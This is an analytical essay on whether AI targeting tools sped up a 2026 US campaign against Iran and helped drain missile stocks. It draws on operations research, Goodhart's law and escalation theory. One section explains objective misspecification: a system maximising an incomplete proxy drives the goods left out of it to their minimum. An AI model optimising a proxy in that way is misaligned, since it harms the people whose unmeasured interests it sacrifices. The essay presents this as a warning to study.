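Defenders can save interceptors by checking whether the first shot hit before firing again. Glazebrook and Washburn give the example of a weapon that works 90 percent of the time. Firing two at once succeeds 99 percent of the time. Firing one, checking, and firing a second only if the first misses has the same success rate but uses 1.1 weapons on average. Against 1,000 missiles, that means about 1,100 interceptors instead of 2,000. But a fast ballistic missile may not leave enough time for a second shot.

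A force attacking buildings usually has time to check the damage before firing again, if its analysts can keep up. The air force in the earlier example, which assessed only a quarter of its strikes, would have to send a second weapon against most targets in case the first failed, or accept more failures. Faster damage assessment would let it achieve the same result with fewer munitions.

When interceptors run short, it can be right to leave some places undefended. Hosein and Athans illustrate this with ten missiles aimed at one site. Each missile that gets through has a 90 percent chance of destroying the site, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its missile. The site has a 14 percent chance of surviving with one interceptor per missile and a 69 percent chance with two. A commander with 20 interceptors and two such sites would save 0.27 sites on average by dividing the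 interceptors equally, and 0.69 by using them all to defend one site. Concentrating interceptors this way requires knowing where each missile will land. Without that information, Hosein and Athans write, the best the defence can do is shoot down as many of the most dangerous missiles as possible.

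## What goes wrong when success is counted in targets struck?

The calculations in the previous section assumed a numerical value for each target. Real staffs seldom have such values, so they use something they can count instead. Operations researchers judge an operation by a quantity they call a measure of effectiveness, and they learned in the Second World War that a sensible-looking measure can easily lead to a bad decision.

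### Guns on merchant ships

*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) collects the wartime work of the US Navy's operations research group, to which Morse and Kimball both belonged. One case concerns antiaircraft guns on merchant ships. The authorities nearly decided that the guns weren't worth fitting because they did not shoot down enemy planes. An analyst then pointed out that the guns made attackers bomb less accurately, so a ship that had them was less likely to sink. The guns were meant to save ships, so they were valuable even though they seemed useless when judged by aircraft shot down.

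Convoys raised a similar problem, because the right measure was the share of all ships crossing the ocean that submarines sank, rather than the number sunk in each attack. German submarines sank about as many ships when they attacked a large convoy as a small one. If a pack sank three ships either way, it sank 10 percent of a convoy of 30 but only 5 percent of a convoy of 60. The navy enlarged its convoys, which also gave each one more escorts, and the submarines eventually went elsewhere.

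Morse and Kimball also compared four uses of British-based aircraft in the second half of 1942:

| Use of the aircraft | Merchant ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat of attack | About 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay for submarines | 4–5 |
| Escorting all convoys, threatened or not | About 3 |
| Bombing submarine bases | About 1 |

The analysts based the last figure on the time submarines spent out of action. The raids on the bases sank no submarines, but the damage kept submarines in port for about 15 submarine-months. A submarine on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so 1,100 flights saved about 12 ships. Counting submarines sunk would have scored these raids at zero, and counting flights would have made all four uses look equally good. A count of targets struck has much the same weakness as a count of flights, because a missile launcher and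 an empty warehouse each add one.

In another wartime study, the British Admiralty measured damage to cruisers by the months each ship spent out of service. It counted a sunk cruiser as 36 months because a new one took about that long to build. Bombs accounted for more than half of the cruisers damaged or sunk, but those hit by torpedoes lost, on average, about three times as many months as those hit by bombs. Morse and Kimball favoured measuring in months because no amount of money can provide a ship before the dockyard has finished it.

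The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports the Pentagon's estimate that $22.3 billion worth of munitions had been used in the Iran war by late June. That total doesn't show how long each type of missile will take to replace.

Morse and Kimball warned that a unit of measurement can "prejudice the results by omitting important aspects of the problem". For example, they saw no adequate way to quantify bombing's effect on morale. They advised analysts to leave such effects out of the figures but tell the commander about the omission.

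### The body count in Vietnam

The best-known military example of a bad measure is the body count, the number of enemy dead that American units reported in Vietnam. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army tried to measure its progress there, begins with Normandy in 1944, where Allied commanders could see on a map whether they were winning. Vietnam had no clear front lines, and holding ground was no longer much evidence of progress.

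In February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the American commander, General William Westmoreland, several goals for the year, including raising the share of the population living in secure areas and inflicting losses on the enemy at least as fast as it could put new men into the field. McNamara called the point where losses exceeded what the enemy could sustain the "crossover point", according to The New Republic's *The Vietnamization of Afghanistan*. Finding that point meant comparing losses with replacements, as in the missile calculations, and this required counting the enemy dead.

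Westmoreland believed that wearing down the enemy's forces had to come before any major effort to secure the villages. That autumn he launched Operation Attleboro northwest of Saigon. It grew to 21 infantry battalions and 24 artillery batteries. Aircraft flew more than 1,600 sorties and dropped 12,000 tons of bombs. General William DePuy, who took charge of the fighting, was very satisfied with the results. Daddis considers the gains short-lived. The Americans were preoccupied with enemy units and overlooked the political organisation in the villages, from which the Vietcong drew much of their power.

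The American command in Vietnam collected more than 180 different metrics, and Westmoreland was cautious about the accuracy of the body count, according to War on the Rocks, which relies mostly on Daddis. Daddis calls it an "inaccurate simplification" to say, as many histories do, that the Army simply used body counts to tell whether it was winning. None of these metrics described the war well enough to guide American leaders. The body count did the most harm among units in the field, where it gave people a reason to exaggerate and commanders relied on it too much. "We might count the same guy five times," Dallas Owens, a veteran and military analyst, told The New Republic.

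So it would not be enough to show that senior officers in the Iran war understood the limits of a strike count. Westmoreland also had doubts about the body count, but the units below him kept inflating it. Collecting more numbers doesn't help much either if none of them measures the aim.

Strike counts are probably more accurate than body counts, because an air force keeps records of its flights and weapons, but they can still measure the wrong thing.

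### What an incomplete objective does

AI safety researchers call a general form of this problem objective misspecification, in which a system optimises a proxy that leaves out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what happens to the things left out.

Their model has a person who cares about several goods and a machine that can change how much there is of each. One of their examples is a video site whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of what they watch and the well-being of the community. The assumptions are:

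- true value U(s₁, …, s_L) rises with the amount of each of the L goods
- resources are limited: C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each good
- no good i can fall below a minimum, bᵢ
- the machine's proxy rises with J of the goods and ignores the rest, with J smaller than L
- the machine keeps improving the proxy until it has done as well as it can

The first theorem states that if the machine settles on a final state, every good missing from the proxy is at its minimum.

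To prove this, suppose the machine has settled and one of the omitted goods is still above its minimum. Reducing that good slightly would free resources to increase one of the goods that the proxy does count. The new state is possible and scores higher on the proxy, so the machine had not yet done as well as it could. The proof doesn't require the machine to be hostile to the omitted good, because any amount above the minimum is a resource the machine could use for something else.

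Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may do no harm, since the omitted good may be worth less than what replaces it. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, because swapping one good for another may be worthwhile at first and harmful later. In the video example, true value rises at the start, then levels off and falls while the proxy keeps improving, so good early results are weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

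The first theorem applies to a stock of missiles. If the measure leaves out missiles held in reserve, and a staff raises the measure as far as it can, the reserve ends at zero. The unlimited losses in the second theorem don't apply directly, because the stock can't fall below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can keep gaining by changing the proxy at regular intervals so that it always includes whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. A commander might sensibly count air defence sites destroyed in the first week of a war and give more weight to the remaining missiles in the second. If the campaign moves faster, someone has to change the proxy more often.

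### A hundred missiles

The following invented case shows how a faster staff can make a bad measure worse. A force has 100 missiles. It fires s of them and keeps the other 100 − s in reserve. The value of both together is:

- value = √s + √(100 − s)

The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first missile fired is worth 1 and the hundredth only about 0.05, as one would expect if the staff strikes the best targets first. Returns also diminish for missiles held in reserve.

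| Missiles fired | Missiles held | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 90 | 12.65 |
| 40 | 60 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

Suppose the force judges its staff by the number of targets struck, but the staff can process only 40. The force strikes 40 targets, and the result is 14.07, very close to the best possible 14.14, so nobody has reason to question the measure.

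Then new software removes the limit. With the same instructions and the same missiles, the staff fires all 100. Strikes rise by 150 percent, but the value falls to 10, the same as if the force had fired nothing. The measure was always bad, but it had done no damage because the staff was too slow to fire so many missiles.

A smaller improvement in speed would have done no harm, because the value would have stayed at 14.07 if the software had let the staff process 60 targets. About two-thirds of the loss comes from the last ten missiles, so the problem could go unnoticed until quite late.

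A slow staff is also an unreliable safeguard. If it could process only ten targets, the value would be 12.65, and software that raised the limit to 40 would clearly improve the result. A staff that compared each strike with the missile's shadow price would stop at 50, however fast its software was.

The result also depends on how much the reserve matters. If we multiply the second square root by a weight w, where w = 1 gives the case above, striking 40 targets is worth 6.32 + 7.75w and striking 100 is worth 10. The two are equal when w is about 0.47. If the country gives its reserve less weight than that, removing the limit makes it better off, even though the measure still leaves out the reserve.

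### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this to the principal–agent problem in economics, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. Westmoreland's headquarters had much the same relationship with its units in the field.

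David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional kind, the measure contains errors, so choosing the highest scores also selects for overestimates. If software ranks thousands of possible targets, some will be near the top only because somebody overestimated their importance.

The extremal kind, in which a measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values, matters most for tempo. With the hundred missiles, additional strikes add value up to 50 and reduce it after that. More accurate information about each target would correct some of the overestimates in the ranking, but the staff would still not know to stop at 50.

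In the causal kind, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. A winning air force tends to strike many targets, partly because it already controls the sky, so striking more targets won't necessarily make an air force win.

Finally, in the adversarial kind, somebody exploits the measure. Owens's fellow soldiers did this when they counted one body five times. An enemy could do it too by setting out decoys, since each hit on a decoy raises the attacker's score and uses up a weapon.

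### Does the theorem describe the Iran war?

No public evidence shows that the Maven Smart System maximises the number of targets struck, or any other single number. Officials quoted by Klare described it as a way to identify the most important targets, and the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a Washington Post report that the system ranked targets by importance. People decide what counts as important, and they can change those judgments during a war. Central Command told the inspector general that it kept adjusting the mission after the campaign began.

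The ranking is a limited safeguard because it determines the order of the strikes but not when to stop. The staff with a hundred missiles also hit its best targets first and still fired too many.

The way US forces behaved is better evidence. Central Command probably slowed down after the first day to save long-range missiles, which it would not have done if it had wanted only the highest count. Admiral Cooper also probably would not have advised the president in July to halt the bombing around the Strait of Hormuz if that had been the only goal.

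The theorem's assumption of a shared resource is also only partly true here. Striking more targets drew down the missile reserve most directly in the first week or so, before US forces could switch to guided bombs. The number of Patriots left depended mainly on what Iran launched.

The theorem is therefore a poor literal model of the campaign, but it is still useful for a narrower prediction. If a staff is rewarded for strikes and nobody argues for preserving the reserve, faster software will tend to reduce the reserve. Whether anything like that happened in Iran depends on how commanders judged their staffs, which can't be determined from the software alone.

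### Software, incentives or the political aim

Steven Feldstein, a Carnegie Endowment scholar quoted in O'Connor, says that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that these systems don't deal with whether more strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Most of this criticism concerns people, since software for finding targets can't reasonably be expected to decide whether a war is worth fighting. Feldstein does see one danger in the software itself, which is that it now combines so much of the intelligence that a flaw in its design can have outsized effects. In a book quoted in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), the sociologist Anthony King complains that much writing on the subject has "fetishized AI as a technology" and ignored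 how organisations use it.

The American command seems to have valued volume and speed. Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports that the command publicised the figure of 5,000 targets in ten days, and that an official at a press conference on 10 March promised "our most intense day" yet. DefenseScoop quotes Cooper praising AI tools for reducing work that took hours or days to seconds. Noah Sylvia's remark about pressure to create targets more quickly also suggests that speed was a priority.

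It is plausible, but so far unproven, that Central Command's targeting staff worked to raise the number of targets struck for its own sake. Governments at war publicise large numbers whether or not they use them internally to measure success. Nobody has published the criteria Central Command used to judge its targeting staff, or testimony from its officers comparable to veterans' accounts of the body count in Vietnam.

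The evidence for an unclear political aim is stronger, because much of it is official. The inspector general's report gives two versions of the mission. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States wanted to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and ensure Iran never has nuclear weapons. General Caine spoke more broadly of defending the United States and destroying Iran's ability to "conduct and sustain combat operations". The full mission statement is secret. *The Pentagon classified the mission statement for Operation Epic Fury* (Nieberg and Slayton, 2026) adds that officials have been reluctant to commit to a timeline.

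The public aims differ in how far bombing can achieve them, though a secret mission statement may be clear to the officers who can read it. A staff can count sunk ships and wrecked missile factories, but whether Iran "never" has nuclear weapons depends on what Iranian governments decide over decades, which a count of strikes can't measure. If leaders don't explain how the strikes are supposed to affect those decisions, the staff can measure only the destruction.

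Other critics blame decisions made above the targeting staff. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, relays a diplomat's view that the United States underestimated Iran's resilience, overestimated the chances of regime change and didn't foresee Iran's countermoves. Marcus calls the piece a hot take and paraphrases the diplomat from memory, so it is little more than opinion. John Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed "yet again" in Iran, even with help from AI. If it also failed in earlier wars, when targeting was much slower, AI can't be the main reason for the failure.

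### Did the campaign succeed?

*Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran*, the War Department's account of Cooper's Senate testimony in the spring, quotes him as saying that his forces "achieved our military objectives" in less than 40 days. He based this on the campaign's effects rather than the number of targets struck, telling senators that 90 percent of Iran's defence industry was destroyed, that its navy would not begin to rebuild for five to ten years, and that weapons and money had stopped flowing to Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis.

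These are much better measures than a strike count, because they describe what the strikes did to Iran. General Caine's summary at the ceasefire, reported in Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), included measures of both effort and effect. His figures for effort were more than 13,000 targets, 4,000 of which US forces had engaged in real time, and around 10,000 air missions. He also said the strikes had destroyed around 80 percent of Iran's air defences, which is an effect.

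Claims about effects are harder to check. In the same testimony, Cooper said that Iran's defence industry was 90 percent destroyed and that it was "degraded by 90%", which could imply quite different recovery times. The estimates come from the command that carried out the strikes. Larry Lewis's warning about failing to check results applies to these estimates as much as to civilian casualties.

Later events support part of Cooper's case. He said Iran could no longer attack with its former mass and scale, and its summer attacks were smaller, though still deadly. But the war continued, and in August Scripps News' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported that there was still no way out in sight, although President Trump had repeatedly said the war was won.

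Cooper and Feldstein can therefore both be largely right. Cooper was speaking about military objectives, most of which concern Iran's weapons and factories, while Feldstein meant a lasting political result. Iran could lose most of its missile industry and still have enough drones and missiles to keep tankers out of the strait, which may be all its government needs to hold out.

Feldstein goes further, saying that an excessive focus on the number of targets struck "compromised the ability to secure a meaningful victory". That is true only if a campaign with better measures could have won such a victory. By Arquilla's argument, bombing might not have produced one whatever the staff measured. With a better measure, American leaders might still have learned sooner, while they had more interceptors left, that the strikes were not changing Iranian leaders' minds.

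## Did AI targeting cause the munitions shortage?

The strikes left the United States short of missiles, as the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed in September, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). AI targeting contributed to the shortage only if it led US forces to fire more scarce weapons than they otherwise would have, and whether it did varies by weapon.

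### Interceptors, cruise missiles and bombs

RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War*, which draws on the Payne Institute's ledger, estimates that the United States and its partners used 11,294 munitions worth about $26 billion in 16 days. At least $19 billion of this was for defensive interceptors. Crews fire these in response to Iranian launches, so targeting software has no direct effect on how many they use.

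Some crews seem to have fired far too many interceptors. RUSI mentions 10 or 11 fired at one missile, and eight Patriots at one drone. It also reports that Ukrainian advisers in the region thought the defenders were "firing thoughtlessly". More careful firing would have saved interceptors regardless of how many targets the bombers struck.

AI is more likely to have increased the use of cruise missiles, because American staffs chose when to fire them. The usual explanation is that US forces needed these missiles while Iran's air defences still worked, but they relied on other weapons then too. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) quotes an American count of more than 2,000 targets in the first four days. The 375 Tomahawks fired in those days could have hit fewer than a fifth of them.

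Air defences don't explain the later Tomahawk launches as well as the earlier ones. RUSI's article puts Tomahawk use at just over 500 in the first 16 days, while later reports put the total for the 39 days at more than 1,000. If both are right, US forces fired about half of that total after their aircraft could bomb much of Iran. Some of these missiles may have gone to areas Iran still defended, or to urgent targets that no aircraft could reach in time. The early estimate may also have missed some launches. But if hurried staffs wasted cruise missiles, they probably did so in those later weeks.

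Guided bombs are still plentiful, according to CSIS. If AI doubled the number dropped per day, it tired crews and wore out aircraft sooner but did little to cause the shortage.

Planners did ration bunker-busting bombs, the heavy bombs that can reach underground missile sites. FPRI estimates that US forces used eight of the largest in the first four days, almost a quarter of what remained. According to a New York Times report carried in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), planners often chose to seal the entrances of these sites rather than destroy them, partly to keep enough bombs for possible wars with North Korea and China. This is the best public evidence that planners took a later war into account. Saving the bombs also had a drawback, since by May Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities.

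### Did software set the pace?

CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in daily strikes, while RUSI says only that AI "seemingly enabled" the pace. Al-Monitor (2026) assumes that Maven played a central role, although the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how it performed. Apart from the Army exercises described earlier, the evidence for these claims is mostly how fast the strikes came.

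The US military's comparison with its 2003 invasion of Iraq casts doubt on the tenfold figure. It said the first 24 hours against Iran involved roughly "double the scale" of the firepower used on the first day against Iraq, Airwars reports. Firepower doesn't measure the number of targets, since more precise weapons can hit more targets with the same firepower, but US forces still delivered about half as much firepower in 2003 without AI.

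The first day also depended on work that staffs had done before the war. Defense One (2026) describes how an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of off-limits buildings. A specialist matches the targets with available munitions, planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use the plan to write orders for each unit. According to CSIS, US forces worked from a target list of this kind on the first day, so staffs could have matched weapons to many of the targets long before they were under time pressure.

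Central Command already had Maven in 2024, so the software may have helped to build and sort that list. But a staff with months or years to prepare its targets gains little from software that saves hours. Speed should matter more once the list runs down and the staff needs new targets, and in Iran the pace fell at that stage.

### CSIS's six reasons

CSIS gives six reasons for the low stocks:

1. The war with Iran used between a third and a half of the prewar stock of several key munitions.
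2. After the Cold War, the Pentagon planned for two short regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and bought far fewer munitions.
3. In 1993 it told defence companies to merge or diversify. The number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5, and the survivors kept little spare capacity.
4. Munitions compete badly for money with ships and aircraft, which serve for 30 years and which everyone can see.
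5. Other recent wars and raids used high-end munitions.
6. The United States sent weapons to Ukraine, though CSIS considers this a minor cause except for about 600 Patriots.

The 2026 Iran war used far more Tomahawks than the other conflicts. US forces fired at least 135 at Yemen's Houthi movement under President Biden, 24 in the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iran, and 16 at Islamic State sites in Nigeria that December. The total of at least 175 is about a sixth of the number fired in the 2026 war.

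The earlier wars did much more to reduce the THAAD stock. The Twelve-Day War alone used about 150 of these interceptors, compared with 190 to 290 in the 39 days of fighting in 2026. The Patriots sent to Ukraine are harder to count as losses, because some were newly built or came from European countries and never belonged to the American stock.

The stocks were already small, and take years to refill, because of old decisions about strategy, industry and budgets. CSIS gives the example of long-range anti-ship missiles. The United States has too few for a war with China, but it fired few or none at Iran, so AI targeting there can't have caused that shortage.

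For the weapons that US forces did use heavily, it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the shortage. Firing 1,000 Tomahawks would have depleted the stock much less severely if the United States had owned twice as many, and a small stock would have been less worrying without the war. AI targeting could have increased missile use, but it wasn't the reason the original stock was small.

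AI may also have contributed indirectly, by making leaders more willing to start the war. O'Connor writes that the administration put "an unprecedented level of faith" in automated systems. No published account shows that this faith affected the decision to attack.

### Wars with and without AI targeting

Most of the strike counts in the table come from Airwars, which warns that armed forces count targets, strikes and bombs in different ways. A dash marks a missing or unsuitable figure.

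| War | AI targeting | Pace | Shortages and heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | None | 150 targets in the opening strikes | Over a quarter of one type of Tomahawk in 11 days |
| Iraq, 2003 | None | About half the firepower of Iran's first day in 2026 | – |
| Libya, 2011 | None | About 90 munitions a day | European precision bombs, according to some officials |
| Islamic State, first six months | None | About 17 targets a day | – |
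| Ukraine, since 2022 | Some | – | Ground munitions and Patriots |
| Red Sea and Yemen, 2023–25 | Maven available by 2024 | Just under 20 targets a day in the 2025 campaign | Hundreds of naval interceptors |
| Gaza, 2023 | Gospel and Lavender | About 430 targets a day for 35 days | Some American weapons that Israel asked for |
| Lebanon, 2024 | Israeli systems | 1,600 targets on the first day, 280 later that week | – |
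| Iran, June 2025 | Probably | About 75 Israeli targets a day | About 150 THAAD interceptors |
| Iran, 2026 | Maven | About 340 American targets a day | Interceptors and standoff missiles |

US forces used up cruise missiles quickly in 1991 without any AI. A magazine report of 28 January, 11 days into the war, says they had fired more than 240 conventionally armed Tomahawks, a little over a quarter of the inventory. The report is in GulfLINK (1996), a Defense Department archive on the Gulf War. By 1 February they had fired 278, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *February 1991*. In 2026, US forces took 39 days to fire about a third of their Tomahawks.

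The war in Libya suggests that even a slow campaign can run short of ordinary guided bombs. FPRI puts total use there at about 20,000 munitions between March and October 2011. Less than a month into the campaign, *NATO runs short on some munitions in Libya* (DeYoung and Jaffe, 2011) quoted NATO and American officials who said European forces were running short of precision bombs. The chairman of NATO's military committee and French and British officers denied it, according to *NATO Denies Reported Bomb Shortage in Libya* (Atlantic Council). They had an obvious reason to deny a shortage during a war, so the denials don't settle the matter. If the first account is right, European stocks were too small even for a slow campaign.

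The number of targets struck per day is a poor measure of the ground war in Ukraine, where both sides fire artillery shells. Most of the American equipment sent there was for ground combat, and CSIS says it has played no major role against Iran. *Soaring US munitions demand strains support for Israel, Ukraine, Taiwan* (Robertson, 2024) quotes an analyst who thought the Pentagon was close to the minimum stocks it needed for several ground wars at once. Ukraine and Russia both use some AI in targeting, so the war isn't strictly comparable to the pre-AI wars.

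The campaign in Yemen is a better test of the effect of software alone. In 2025, with Maven available to Central Command, US forces struck just over 1,000 Houthi targets in 52 days. Less than a year later, the same command struck about as many in a day. The war aims, the forces committed and the number of targets in each country must account for much of the difference. The Navy had already used hundreds of interceptors against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea before its crews learned to shoot down drones with cheaper weapons.

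In the Twelve-Day War, American forces fired an average of 12 or 13 THAAD interceptors a day. In 2026 they fired 5 to 7 a day, although US forces alone struck more than four times as many targets per day as Israel had in 2025. Iran's missile launches explain the rate of interceptor use much better than the pace of the bombing.

### What Gospel changed in Gaza

Gaza is better evidence that AI can raise the pace of a campaign. Israel's Gospel system recommends sites to bomb, while Lavender reportedly marks individual people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes his claim in a +972 Magazine investigation based on conversations with seven current and former Israeli intelligence personnel.

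Taken literally, Kochavi's figures amount to a 730-fold increase. But in November 2022, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*, he said AI allowed military intelligence to find as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, a twelvefold increase. He may have been talking about different things in the two statements. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites press reports that AI found around 200 targets in the whole 2021 war, or two days' output at the rate Kochavi described.

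The number of targets Israel struck rose far less. Totals reported by +972 Magazine work out to about 155 a day in 2008, 190 in 2012, 100 to 120 in 2014 and 136 in 2021. In the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, Israel struck about 430 a day. The pace in 2021, when Israel first used Gospel in a war, was slower than in 2012, but it had roughly tripled by late 2023.

Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Israel's air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In the war that began in 2023, it continued its strikes. The Jewish Press (2024) reports that when the prewar target database began to run down, the AI system Gospel quickly produced hundreds of new targets. AI may therefore have done more to sustain a high rate of strikes than to increase the number on the first day.

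Israel had also changed its targeting staff and rules. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that in 2019 the army set up a directorate with hundreds of staff to build a bank of targets before any war, and it casts doubt on whether Gospel can produce complete targets on its own. The army also loosened its rules. One security official told +972 Magazine that staff had not regularly marked the homes of junior Hamas members in the past but could now mark them all. Looser rules like these would make the target list longer even if people compiled it by hand.

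In the same investigation, a source who worked in the new targeting unit said its staff felt they were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". This supports the worry about bad measures of success in at least one armed force that uses AI. Nobody has published similar testimony about Central Command.

The United States sent Israel tens of thousands of bombs and shells after October 2023. General CQ Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the US military lacked the capacity to provide some of the other weapons Israel wanted, according to Robertson. Of these wars, Gaza comes closest to showing that AI helped drain a stockpile, but the looser rules and the larger staff probably also increased demand for munitions.

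### Why did Iran launch fewer missiles?

If AI helped US and Israeli forces destroy Iranian launchers sooner, it made the interceptor shortage less severe. But the loss of launchers doesn't fully explain why Iran's missile attacks fell by 90 percent after the fifth day.

Israel said attackers had disabled 70 percent of the launchers by Day 16. If that is correct, and they disabled the same share of the remaining launchers each day, they had disabled only about 31 percent by Day 5. They probably worked faster at first. But to account for the whole drop in missile attacks, they would have had to disable 90 percent in five days, more than Israel claimed after 16.

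Later estimates make the gap larger. In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that about half the launchers were intact. Israel's estimate was 20 to 25 percent because it excluded launchers that strikes had buried or trapped in tunnels. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "completely wrong". By May, according to the New York Times report, American intelligence agencies thought Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and prewar missiles. Many launchers that strikes had put out of action were evidently still usable once Iran dug them out.

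Iran may also have been saving its missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran remains a stubborn foe after absorbing massive US-Israeli attacks* (2026) cites counts by ACLED, a conflict-monitoring group, of almost 100 Iranian strikes on 1 March, 53 the next day, and an average of about 30 a day over the last three weeks of the month. If Iran had kept losing launchers at the steady rate above and nothing else had changed, its attacks would have fallen by another four-fifths in those three weeks. Kelly Grieco, a military analyst, told the newspaper the pattern made her wonder whether it was "a capacity issue or a strategy issue".

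According to The Express Tribune, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment likewise thought Iran might be preserving its launchers by slowing its launches and relying more on drones. The Institute for the Study of War reports an Israeli claim that missile crews were deserting and refusing orders. These explanations can all be partly true. The bombing may also have had an effect, because crews who expect an aircraft overhead have good reason to stay in their tunnels.

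Launches can also fall without AI or a very fast campaign. Iran's missile fire fell 82 percent over the first five days of the June 2025 war, according to *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* by JINSA, a Washington think tank that supports close US–Israeli military ties. Israel struck about 75 targets a day in that war, while the United States and Israel together struck roughly 1,000 a day at the start of the 2026 war. The percentage falls in the two wars are similar, but Iran started from much larger salvos in 2025, and JINSA says Iranian fire fell about three times faster in 2026. Analysts also disagreed in 2025 about whether Iran was losing launchers or saving missiles, according to JINSA's *Iran Is Shooting Fewer Missiles at Israel*.

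The hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991 is an even better warning. Iraq launched about five a day in the first ten days and slightly more than one a day after that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey, quoted on PBS Frontline's *weapons* page, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what they hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other things that looked like launchers on their sensors. Aircrews saw 42 launches but found the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases.

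AI could improve on that record, since computer vision can search far more images than a pilot can. Egozi reports in *AI-Powered Target Bank Warfare* that Maven helped US forces strike targets in Iran that appeared only briefly, but relies on unnamed defence sources. But sources told Britzky and colleagues that Iranian crews had some success in firing and then moving away. AI may have helped find launchers, but no public evidence shows how many, or how many interceptors this saved.

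### Evidence that would separate AI from the war plan

The most useful document would be the war plan as of 27 February, with the number of targets planned for each day and the weapon chosen for each target. If US forces fired about as many Tomahawks as planned, the plan explains most of the Tomahawk use, though investigators would still have to ask whether AI had helped write it. If they fired many more, the targeting records should show why. Staffs might have added targets that Maven recommended, or replaced a planned bomb with a cruise missile that could arrive sooner.

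Investigators would also need to know whether targeting ever limited the pace of strikes. It probably did if crews often returned with unused bombs because they had no approved targets.

An exercise could test how AI targeting affects missile use. The Army could give several staffs the same target list, stocks and aircraft, let half of them use Maven, and compare how many scarce missiles each staff fired and what it achieved. Repeating the exercise with a penalty for every missile used would show how much missile use depends on the instructions rather than the software.

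Investigators could compare the time from detecting a launcher to striking it with and without AI, then check the wreckage for decoys. Even with a complete record of the strikes, historians would need Iranian orders or testimony from the surviving crews to learn why they held their fire.

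## Does a faster campaign make escalation harder to control?

Iran's missile launches fell in March, possibly because it was holding missiles back. A government that deliberately fires less may be offering to limit the war, but its enemy has to notice the offer, interpret it and respond. A campaign that strikes hundreds of targets a day may leave little time for that, whether its speed comes from software or an old war plan.

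Escalation is a rise in the violence of a conflict (vertical escalation) or its spread to new places and participants (horizontal escalation). Governments try to manage it when they want to pursue a goal through war without letting the war grow much larger.

### Limits, signals and pauses

Much of the theory comes from two Americans who wrote in the 1960s, when people feared nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The economist Thomas Schelling treated war as a form of bargaining in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army can take a hill without the enemy's consent, but a government has to decide to give up, and it does so to avoid further damage. Past damage shows that the attacker is serious, but giving up won't undo it.

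A threat must therefore come with a promise. The enemy must believe that it will be attacked if it refuses and spared if it agrees. Schelling also saw that enemies can settle on limits without a treaty if the limits are obvious to both. In the Korean War, for example, neither side used nuclear weapons, and American bombers generally stayed out of China.

The strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. Payne (2026) explains in *AI Arms and Influence* that the ladder has recognisable thresholds, and that a side has "escalation dominance" if it can make its opponent retreat by credibly threatening to climb to the next level. The ladder is a less helpful model when the opponent can shift the fighting elsewhere, for example by attacking oil tankers because it can't win in the air.

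Both theories assume that each side pauses long enough to see what the other does, and that the opponent still has a government able to answer. A rough formula gives the cost of not pausing:

- targets struck before a reply = targets per day × days needed to receive and understand the reply

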